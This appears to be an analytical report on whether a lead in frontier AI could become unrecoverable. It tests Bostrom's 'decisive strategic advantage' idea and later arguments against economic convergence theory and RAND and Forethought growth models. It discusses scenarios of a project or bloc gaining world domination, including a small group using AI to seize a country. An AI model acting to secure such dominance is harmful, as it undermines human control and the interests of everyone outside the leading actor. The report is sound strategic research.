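# Whether a lead in frontier AI can become unrecoverable: a test against the evidence on economic catch-up

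## The claim about AI leads and the economics of catching up

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given date. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build them, and at any moment one company or country is ahead. Some writers on AI think even a short lead could grow until no rival could close it. Others expect rivals to imitate the leader and catch up, as they have with most earlier technologies. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the closely related problem of whether poor countries catch up with rich ones, and why some do not.

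Suppose one AI developer, the leader, finishes a system in January, and another, the follower, finishes an equally good one in July. If both keep working in the same way, the follower will reach every later milestone six months after the leader. It may lose customers because of the delay, but it will still get there. Now suppose the January system is good enough to do AI research. For six months, the leader can use it to help develop a better system, while the follower has no equivalent. Whether the follower can ever catch up depends on how much the leader gains in those months and how much of what it learns leaks out.

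### Where the claim comes from

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known name, "decisive strategic advantage". By the definition quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an actor has such an advantage if its technology and other advantages are enough for it to "achieve complete world domination". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises the chapter in which Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could get that far ahead. In the historical races Bostrom looked at, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years in front. Whether such a gap matters depends on the speed of "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, AI far beyond it. A follower six months behind would go through nearly all of a ten-year takeoff alongside the leader, but if takeoff lasted three months,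 the leader would finish before the follower began. Where progress accelerates, a follower that starts its own takeoff before the leader finishes may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom also allowed that the size of the gap would change if ideas spread, or if a government regulated the leader or took its winnings.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contributed a dissent to the same post. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. He argued that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the tool makes up for the difference in size, and that the group usually earns more by selling the tool than by hiding it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold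 jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Its work would then be worth ten trillion dollars, which he noted in the comments is still a modest fraction of world output. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. In his view, anyone who expects AI to give a decisive advantage has to explain what makes it an unusual technology.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that an AI project could gain a decisive lead without any sudden jump in progress. He granted Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it was thirty years earlier. For instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If history runs ten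 to a hundred times faster, a thirty-year lead becomes a lead of between four months and three years, and leads of that length are common. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. People would go on leaking and spying at a human pace however fast the technology moved, so a company that kept its discoveries secret might hold its lead long enough to use it. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30 percent or more. He admitted that his military history was impressionistic, but that was not the argument's main weakness.

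In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of the argument. He had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks, and the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If the leader holds 90 secret ideas and the follower discovers 30 a year, the lead is three years. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the follower discovers 300 a year, and the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 900 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

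Kokotajlo compares a race in which every project keeps its findings to itself to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nine-tenths of the acceleration comes instead from a wind that blows on both cars, meaning public research that everyone can use, the lead in distance still grows a little, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. He thought his conclusion would probably still hold if a single corporation did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. But the argument now depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own and stays secret, which one can try to measure.

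By 2024 the idea was moving from philosophy into policy, and advocates of an American race to superintelligence were applying it to nations rather than projects. They argued that a lead of months could settle the military balance between states. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that they seldom use Bostrom's term. Company leaders have put forward milder versions. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for strict controls on the export of advanced chips to China. He wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful systems, at least for a while. He called it unclear whether this would last, but wrote that because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

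Parker Whitfill doubts that self-improvement favours the leader at all. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid for the two earlier steps. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to stop its model from helping competitors, and Whitfill asks whether anyone has shown that this is legally or technically possible. A developer can also keep its best model for internal use, which he thinks is more likely. The leader then gives up some revenue to protect its lead, the trade that Christiano expected most inventors to refuse.

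RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) observes that the two camps often argue from competing intuitions. One is that early leads erode because rivals can invest, imitate and move their resources; the other is that AI lets the leader entrench itself for good. RAND's own simulations produce both outcomes, depending on how strong the feedback is. The disagreement matters for policy because a unilateral slowdown is much less alarming to someone who believes that a lost lead can be won back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes that a slowdown probably needs an international agreement.

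### Why look at countries

There is little evidence from AI on how leads end. There are few leading developers, comparable measurements cover only some years, and nobody has yet seen a lead in self-improving AI from start to finish. Countries provide a far larger sample. *What Remains of Cross-Country Convergence?* (Johnson and Papageorgiou, 2020) uses a version of the Penn World Table that covers 182 countries from 1950 to 2010, with incomes adjusted for differences in purchasing power. Rougher estimates go back two centuries. The paper cites one by the economist Branko Milanovic, in which average income in the industrial countries was three or four times that of less developed ones in the early 1800s and at least twenty times by 1950.

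So a lead in industrial technology widened for well over a century, even though anyone could observe steam engines and railways. The historian of growth Angus Maddison blamed colonialism as well as the Industrial Revolution, and countries under foreign rule had little freedom to choose how to respond. After 1950, the followers' growth varied enormously. South Korea went from low to high income within fifty years. China was among the ten slowest-growing countries of the 1960s and the fastest-growing of both the 1980s and the 1990s. Niger would need 734 years to reach the middle-income threshold of a little over 3,000 dollars a head if it kept growing at its average rate from 1995 to 2010. Economists can compare the followers that caught up with those that didn't to study what distinguished them.

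### Why poorer economies might grow faster

Most of this research starts from a model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published separately in 1956. In the model an economy grows by saving part of its output and investing it in capital: machines, buildings, roads. Each further unit of capital per worker adds less than the one before. A farm's first tractor transforms the work, while its tenth mostly stands in the barn. Meanwhile a fixed share of all capital wears out each year. With population and technology held constant, capital per worker grows at the rate

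$$g_k = \frac{s\,f(k)}{k} - \delta$$

where *k* is capital per worker, *f*(*k*) the output a worker produces with it, *s* the share of output saved, and δ the share of capital that wears out.

The whole prediction comes from the fact that output per unit of capital, *f*(*k*)/*k*, falls as capital accumulates. Take an economy in which output per worker is the square root of capital per worker, people save 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. With 4 units of capital per worker, capital grows by 10 percent a year. With 16 units it grows by 2.5 percent. At 36 units, the steady state, it stops growing because all the saving goes to replacing worn-out capital. A country that starts with 4 units and one that starts with 16 both end at 36, and the poorer one grows faster on the way.

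The early literature mostly assumed that all countries share the same technology, which Johnson and Papageorgiou call an assumption that is "not innocuous". They describe an alternative from the economist Philippe Aghion in which a follower's productivity rises each year by some fraction of its distance from the worldwide frontier, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. If that fraction is *c* and the frontier grows at rate *g*, the follower settles at a share *c*/(*c* + *g*) of the leader's level. With *c* at 8 percent and *g* at 2 percent, the follower settles at 80 percent of the leader's level, a lag of about eleven years. If *g* rises to 8 percent and *c* stays the same, the follower drops to half the leader's level but is less than nine years behind. An acceleration can therefore widen the gap in level while shortening it in time, which is the distinction Kokotajlo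 draws. The gap in level eventually stops widening, provided that the follower keeps copying.

Under the strong claim about AI, returns do not diminish. If better AI makes the next improvement easier, the actor with the most capability can grow fastest. Economists also have models with constant or increasing returns, in which an economy may have several steady states or none, and where it ends up can depend on where it began.

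### What economists mean by convergence

Johnson and Papageorgiou define convergence to mean that a country's income in the long run does not depend on its starting point. This is stricter than the common reading, in which convergence often means only that incomes are getting closer together. Under the stricter definition, the convergence hypothesis implies that no head start lasts for ever, so it bears directly on whether a lead in AI can last.

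Economists speak of absolute convergence, or unconditional convergence, when poorer countries grow faster than richer ones whatever their other characteristics. Conditional convergence is the weaker claim that a country grows faster the further it is below its own steady state, which can differ from other countries'. If the people in the example above save 15 percent instead of 30, growth stops at 9 units of capital per worker, and output per worker is half as high. Two countries with these saving rates can each converge to their own steady state while one stays twice as rich as the other. The poorer country could close this gap, but only by changing the habits or institutions that keep its steady state lower.

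A convergence club is a group whose members approach one another but not the members of other groups. Clubs can form when there are several steady states. Suppose that poor families have more children and that rapid population growth keeps incomes low. Some countries may then settle at low income with fast population growth and others at high income with slow population growth, depending on where they started. A country in the poor club will slide back after a little help unless the help is large enough to move it into the other group. Johnson and Papageorgiou plot growth from 1960 to 2010 against income in 1960 and find that the poorer countries grew faster within the low-, middle- and high-income groups but not across the whole sample. They caution that the way one selects countries can produce this kind of pattern by itself, so the finding is consistent with clubs but does not prove that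 they exist.

Economists mainly use two statistics to test these ideas, both explained in *Converging to Convergence*, a tutorial based on a 2021 study of the same name by Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You. Beta-convergence means that poorer countries grow faster than richer ones. It is named after the slope, β, in a regression of growth on initial income, where a negative slope indicates catch-up. Sigma-convergence means that the spread of incomes narrows, usually measured by the standard deviation of the logarithm of income per head. Taking the logarithm makes the measure depend on ratios, so doubling everyone's income leaves it unchanged.

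It is easy to assume that if the poorer countries grow faster, the spread must narrow. Three invented countries show otherwise:

| Country | Income per head at the start (dollars) | Income per head after 50 years (dollars) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 16,000 | 5.7% |
| B | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2.8% |
| C | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0% |

The country that started poorest grew fastest and the one that started richest did not grow, so there is strong beta-convergence. But because A and C traded places, the richest country has four times the income of the poorest at both dates, with the third exactly in between in ratio terms, and the spread (the standard deviation) has not changed. The spread can also stay the same without any overtaking, if bad luck such as wars or collapsing export prices drives incomes apart as much as catch-up brings them together. The tutorial therefore calls beta-convergence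 necessary but not sufficient for sigma-convergence. The example also shows why the spread alone is not enough to judge whether an AI lead is recoverable, since C lost its lead while the spread stayed the same.

To judge a lead in AI by these methods, this report first defines "unrecoverable", because the same race can show a constant lag in months and a growing gap in capability. It then uses models to identify which assumptions make a head start permanent, tests those assumptions against the history of countries, and reviews measurements of the distance between AI developers today. It also checks whether the comparison with countries is valid, since no economy in the historical record had a technology that could do the research needed to develop its own successor.

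## Defining an unrecoverable lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives a version of the strong claim in which whoever first automates AI research "with even a small lead" gains an advantage that nobody can overcome. Whether such a lead would even grow depends on whether one measures it in months, capability or economic weight.

### Three measures of a lead

The time lag is the time between the leader reaching a given level of capability and a follower reaching it. The capability ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's on the same date. The leader's share of world output is the fraction of the world's goods and services that it produces. Each of these can change while another stays the same.

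*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the Oxford research institute Forethought, supposes that the American economy is eight times the size of the British one. Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. At that pace, Britain would need three doublings, or 90 years, to match today's American output. If every economy began to double once a year, the United States would still be eight times as large and its share of world output would not change, but Britain's lag would fall to three years.

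A leader's share of output can also change while its technical lead stays the same. RAND treats the quality of AI and the extent of its use as separate quantities. A developer that runs the same model on twice as many chips may sell far more without improving the model. A country can pull ahead in capability while production grows elsewhere. Forethought describes a scenario in which American AI systems show workers in German factories how to build robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the business, German firms might keep most of the gains.

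Even the time lag can be measured in more than one way. A backward-looking measure finds when the leader was at the follower's present level, while a forward-looking one estimates when the follower will reach the leader's present level. The commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, matched the American frontier of about five months earlier. But on their current trends, the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would equal the best American model about nine months after its release. The backward-looking figure is smaller because it leaves out the leader's newest models, which the follower has not come close to matching.

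Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also measures a lead by how many months the leader could halt and still be ahead. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve to reach a halted leader, because it relies heavily on copying and has less to copy as it gets closer. If both countries then agree to pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, the capability gap stays fixed, but a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up faster the later it resumed. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

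### Two developers on the same path

A simple model makes the comparison with two accelerating cars in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* precise. Two developers have equal resources, work in isolation and copy nothing from each other. Each improves according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\varphi}$$

where *A* is capability, *c* reflects the developer's resources, and φ (phi) describes how present capability affects the speed of further improvement. The follower begins τ (tau) months after the leader. The calendar date does not appear in the equation, so the follower goes through exactly the same stages τ months later. The time lag is τ for ever, whatever the value of φ. In this model the backward-looking lag, the forward-looking lag and the time needed to reach a halted leader are all the same.

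The ratio behaves differently. Dividing the equation by *A* gives each developer's growth rate in percentage terms, *cA*^(φ−1). The logarithm of the ratio changes at the difference between the two growth rates:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{A_L}{A_F} = c\left(A_L^{\varphi-1} - A_F^{\varphi-1}\right)$$

where *L* marks the leader and *F* the follower. If φ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the leader's higher capability gives it the lower growth rate and the ratio shrinks towards 1. If φ equals 1, both terms in the brackets are 1 and the ratio never changes. If φ is above 1, the leader grows faster in percentage terms and the ratio widens.

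Economists call these cases diminishing, constant and increasing returns. When φ is one half, a system four times as capable improves twice as fast in absolute terms, but its percentage growth is only half as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold, based on how much the rate of new discoveries rises when the existing stock of technology rises by 1 percent and outside inputs, such as human researchers, are held constant. If the rate rises by less than 1 percent, growth fizzles out. If it rises by exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by more, technology accelerates by itself. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* states the condition for AI more simply. Doubling research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, must at least double the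 algorithms' quality. Developers can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the process can repeat.

The table shows two developers seven months apart. The leader has a capability of 1 in month 0, and *c* is 0.05 a month.

| Month | Ratio if φ = 0 | Ratio if φ = 1 | Ratio if φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| 12 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.88 |
| 18 | 1.23 | 1.42 | 4.5 |
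| 19.5 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 15 |

The follower is seven months behind in every cell. With φ = 0, the leader would be only 5 percent ahead after ten years. With φ = 2, which gives the same hyperbolic curve that Forethought uses for national output, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises tenfold in about a year. Someone who looked only at capability would then conclude that the follower was falling far behind, even though it was still reaching each level exactly seven months after the leader.

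The constant lag depends on both developers having the same resources at the same stage. If the follower needs seven months for each doubling that takes the leader six, it falls another month behind with every doubling, even under constant returns. The lag shrinks if research gets faster for everyone over time. Suppose that better chips double the speed of research each year at any given level of capability. The follower then goes through each stage with better chips than the leader had, and a six-month lag falls to less than three months within a year.

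### What seven months is worth

If capability doubles every *D* months, a leader that is τ months ahead is 2^(τ/*D*) times as capable as the follower. Seven months is a realistic lag, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by that much on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. With a seven-month lag, the leader is about 2.2 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, about 11 times if it doubles every two months, and 128 times if it doubles every month. Faster doubling could therefore take the follower from just under half the leader's capability to less than 1 percent of it, even if the lag stayed at seven months.

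The result also depends on how capability is measured. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In software engineering it has been doubling about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, when a model seven months behind can handle a three-hour task, the leader can handle one of about ten hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, has instead risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. The scale has no natural zero, so the ratio of two scores means little, and Epoch AI reports differences in points and months. It finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed models.

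If progress on the index follows a straight line, φ appears to be 0. But if each point represents a fixed percentage gain in the length of task a model can do, the same progress is exponential growth in task length, and φ is 1. The ratio between the leader and the follower can therefore shrink on one scale and stay constant on another, so any claim that the leader is pulling away should be based on a scale with some practical meaning. For self-improvement, the natural scale is how much a system speeds up research. Measuring the lead as a time lag avoids this problem, because any scale that ranks the systems in the same order gives the same number of months.

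### What a ceiling changes

With φ = 2, the leader in the table would become infinitely capable in month 20. No real system could, so suppose that physical limits stop all progress at a capability of 40. The leader reaches this limit in month 19.5, when it is 15 times as capable as the follower. It then stops improving, while the follower continues along the same accelerating path. The ratio of their capabilities falls to 4 in month 25, 2 in month 26, and 1 in month 26.5, when the follower also reaches the limit.

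A higher ceiling increases the size of the lead but barely prolongs it. With a ceiling of 400, the ratio peaks at about 141, yet the follower reaches the ceiling less than two weeks later than it would with a ceiling of 40. Increasing returns create the large gap and also let the follower close it quickly.

Some limits may be quite close. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If it already uses half of a chip's potential, AI research can at most double its efficiency. Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of the work. If two steps each account for half the computation used to train a model, eliminating the computation in one step only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary "growth spurts". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise shows that capability will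 not necessarily grow indefinitely just because feedback is strong enough to amplify a small gain today.

A ceiling on AI capability lets a follower draw level only if it is the same for both sides. A follower with permanently fewer chips may level off lower, just as a country that saves less tends towards a lower steady state. Such a follower would remain behind even if it had started first, so the leader's head start would not be the cause of the gap. A limit on the test is also different from a limit on AI. On an index that stops at 100, scores bunch together near the top, and a follower can appear to catch up because the leader's score has no room left to rise.

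If the leader and the follower face the same limits of technology, a head start becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the follower from completing the same course of growth. Forethought imagines that the United States grows faster than other countries, reaches 90 percent of world output, and then runs into those limits. Other countries would eventually catch up. But if the United States had taken control of most of the solar system's resources by then, it would stay dominant after losing its technical lead. The strong claim therefore needs both an argument that AI improves itself and an account of what the leader does with its seven-month lead.

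### Long, widening and unrecoverable leads

A lead is long if the follower needs a long time to reach the leader's present level. Dated test results show how long past leads lasted, but the length of the current one must be forecast. Whether seven months counts as long depends on what the leader can do in that time. RAND calls a temporary lead in AI a "first-mover advantage", and such a lead can be very valuable while it lasts.

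Showing that a lead is widening requires measurements from several dates, and one must specify whether the time lag or the ratio is growing. If the lag grows from seven months to ten and then fourteen, increasing returns alone cannot explain this, because they leave the lag between equal, isolated developers unchanged. The follower must have fewer resources or worse methods, or the leader must be getting help that the follower is not. If the ratio grows while the lag stays the same, the pace of progress has increased.

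*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* concludes, however, that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-reinforcing progress. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. It links the change to models trained to reason before answering and to greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. A new training method can widen the ratio even if humans do all the research. If growth sped up as capability rose while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same, that would be evidence that φ is above 1. This is hard to observe because developers have been adding both.

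An unrecoverable lead is one that the follower cannot close by any feasible effort of its own, absent an outside shock. RAND's definition of a decisive economic advantage is similar, but it requires only that the follower be unable to restore the balance "on relevant strategic timescales", so a lead that lasted thirty years and then vanished could meet it. In its mathematical model, RAND identifies such an advantage by whether feedback makes gaps grow, but a growing gap can still close. The two developers with φ = 2 would pass that test until the leader reached the ceiling, and the follower would still get there seven months later. A large gap does not make a lead unrecoverable either. RAND uses a 100-fold gap in income to classify severe cases, though not to define them. If capability doubled every month, a follower less than seven months behind would have a 100-fold gap in capability. RAND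 also notes that if the follower's ability to catch up strengthened as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

A trend alone cannot show that a lead is unrecoverable, because the follower may not have tried everything it could. Extending China's economic trend from the 1960s would have missed its later rise. Better evidence would be a follower that had resources similar to the leader's and made a sustained effort, but kept falling further behind, measured in time. It would also help to show that the follower had no way around a particular barrier, such as the leader's control over chips that the follower can neither make nor buy.

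## Modelling how an early AI lead could become permanent

There is no real example of an unrecoverable lead to study, so the case for one depends on economic models. Tom Davidson of Forethought modelled countries whose growth speeds up as their output rises. He tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it had more than half of world output and made a determined effort to keep its technology from spreading. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, modelled two blocs in which better technology, wider use of AI and investment in hardware each strengthen the others. In about half of his simulations, the leader ends up at least a hundred times richer than the follower. That share depends heavily on how often he assumed that a lead in AI reinforces itself.

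### How a larger economy could pull away

For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who produced more output and more ideas. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this loop to explain why world output grew faster and faster over the last 10,000 years. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, and income per head in the leading countries has grown at a steady rate for the last 150 years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, would restore the loop, because an economy could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

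His August 2025 essay for Forethought describes accelerating growth with a hyperbolic equation:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy that doubles its output also doubles its growth rate. Output would become infinite at time 1/(*kY*₀), and a larger economy gets there sooner. Real growth would have to slow before then, but by that time the larger economy could be far ahead.

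Suppose that the leader's output is 50 percent larger than the follower's. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent a year, this puts the leader 14 years ahead. If both economies accelerate along the same path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99 percent of their combined output. As with the two isolated developers in the previous section, the time lag stays the same while the ratio of their outputs grows.

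### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

The equation treats every country as a closed economy. It therefore implies that the United States, with eight times Britain's output, should grow eight times as fast, which it plainly does not. Davidson corrects for this by including trade. Countries that trade extensively share the benefits of a larger economy, so growth depends on the size of the trading bloc.

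This works against the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else went on trading, the rest of the world, with three times the output, would grow three times as fast. If the rest of the world started at 3 percent growth a year, the American share would fall under Davidson's equation from 25 percent to 14 percent in 20 years and to less than 5 percent in 30. He also doesn't expect the United States to gain a majority of world output through trade. The other countries could prosper without it, so they would have little reason to accept terms that steadily reduced their share.

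By contrast, a country or bloc with more than half of world output could refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else, and it could use that threat to demand favourable terms. By Davidson's count, the United States and its allies already produce more than half. A narrow majority is a weak advantage, though, because his equation implies that a bloc starting with 51 percent would have to multiply its output about 2,400-fold before its share reached 99 percent. If growth ran into physical limits before then, the smaller bloc would still have a substantial share. A bloc that began with eight units of output to the others' three would need only a 59-fold increase to reach 99 percent.

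Davidson bases the ratio of eight to three on Britain's historical growth. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, according to a footnote in Forethought's essay. American output is now about one third of the rest of the world's combined. If AI increased that ratio eightfold, to eight to three, the United States would produce about 72 percent of the world's output. The same increase would give China two thirds.

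British history is weak support for this scenario. Britain's share of world output rose over 400 years, most of them before the Industrial Revolution, and was still far below half at the end. Britain also lost its lead. According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, other countries had begun to emulate its Industrial Revolution by the late nineteenth century, and the United States had the highest income per head by the beginning of the twentieth. The British example shows that a technological leader can greatly increase its share of world output, but it gives no reason to think that the share would pass one half or that followers would be unable to respond.

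Even a bloc with a majority of world output would need some goods from outside. The United States cannot make advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut output everywhere to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what was left, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, because it would only slow growth for a while. But he assumes that both sides would lose the same share of their output. A leader that depended on a few foreign machines could lose a much larger share than its rivals, and so lose the majority that the strategy requires.

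Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. An American company that sells an advanced robot abroad keeps the revenue, but firms in the buyer's country can take the robot apart and learn to make their own. The sale raises American output today but lowers the American share of world output later. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid many sales its companies wanted to make. Davidson can imagine this if a small group used AI to seize control of the country, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to keep ahead of authoritarian countries. He is least certain about this part of the argument, and in the comments he and Kokotajlo disagree about whether copying would speed up as much as invention.

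The members of a winning bloc would also have reason to fear one another. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. They might foresee this and prefer that nobody form a bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop half of its economy from breaking away.

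Davidson also considers whether one AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its machines could build copies of themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need nine years. He later added that AI might speed up its own development first, in which case robots could multiply faster. He calls it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world.

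### RAND's model of two blocs

Davidson's model links a country's growth to its total output, and the spread of technology is an objection from outside the equation. In RAND's model, the follower's ability to catch up is one of the quantities that decide the result. The model tracks the gap between a leader and a follower in technology (Δ*x*), in the use or "deployment" of AI across the economy (Δ*z*) and in hardware (Δ*h*). Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change according to three equations:

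$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta z}{dt} = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - b\,\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\ 0)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} = \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two blocs are level, a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and a gap of 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The income gap, Δ*y*, depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investment responds at once, the income gap is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. If capital has to build up through saving, the income gap starts at 70 percent of that sum and approaches the full sum over time.

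The other symbols are fixed numbers that describe how strongly one thing affects another:

| Symbol | What it measures | Range per year |
|---|---|---|
| λ*x* | How a technology gap affects its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if the leader's better AI widens it | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ*z* | How fast a deployment gap closes as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ*h* | How fast a hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
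| β | How much the leader's technology gains from wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *b* | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The evidence for these ranges varies. For λ*z*, Sytsma used the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of people. For λ*h*, he used the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from a few tenths of a percent of output, roughly what the world now spends on cloud computing, to 10 percent, a wartime level of spending. He had no evidence for β and ρ, so he deliberately chose wide ranges. At the top of the range for β, a leader that used twice as much AI as the follower would double its technological advantage every year from that experience alone.

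### Three ways for the gap to grow

The simplest way for a gap to grow is self-improvement, where λ*x* is positive: a leader with better AI does research faster, which widens the technology gap even without any contribution from the rest of the economy. If λ*x* is −0.14 instead, copying halves a technology gap in about five years. For two isolated developers like those in the previous section, λ*x* is approximately (φ − 1) times the growth rate of capability, so a positive λ*x* corresponds to increasing returns (φ > 1). Any copying by the follower lowers λ*x*.

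A gap can also grow through learning from deployment, which RAND calls a "development flywheel". Better technology leads to wider use, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. If there is enough hardware, the technology and deployment gaps close only if

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \beta\rho < \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

The first condition fails if self-improvement is stronger than the follower's ability to adopt AI. The second depends on how strong the learning loop is relative to the forces that close the two gaps.

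Suppose that λ*x* and λ*z* are both −0.2, so a fifth of each gap would disappear every year if nothing renewed it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of 0.5, which can sustain a technology gap of only 0.25, so the lead fades. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the same technology gap can sustain a deployment gap of 1.5, which can sustain a technology gap of 2.25. The lead then grows, even though the follower copies just as fast as before, because βρ has risen from 0.01 to 0.09, past the threshold of 0.04.

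The third way is reinvestment in hardware. When chips and data centres are scarce, a bloc can use only as much AI as its hardware allows. This slows the leader at first, but the leader is richer and can buy more hardware. That lets it use more AI, learn more and earn more. With hardware scarce and investment fast, the gap grows without self-improvement if

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

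If λ*x* and λ*h* are both −0.2 and β is 0.3, the lead fades when μ is 0.05 and grows when μ is 0.1. A shortage that seemed to restrain the leader can thus hold back the follower, which has less income to spend on hardware. When capital builds up slowly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap takes longer to appear, but the conditions for the other gaps do not change.

### What the simulations found

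Sytsma simulated 20 years for each of 4,000 combinations of these values, drawing each value uniformly at random from its range. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gained ground in technology, deployment and hardware at rates also chosen at random. Capital adjusted quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

About 20 percent of the runs converged, meaning that the equations would eventually bring the two blocs level. The length of the head start made little difference to this share. It made more difference to how often the leader became at least a hundred times richer within 20 years:

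| Head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold income gap, fast capital | Runs reaching a 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

If two blocs start level, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a 100-fold gap in 20 years. Self-improvement was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a gap of this size. Of the other 82, reinvestment in hardware produced 80 and learning from deployment alone produced 2. The median time to reach that gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it, according to RAND's summary, although some runs with self-improvement took only three years.

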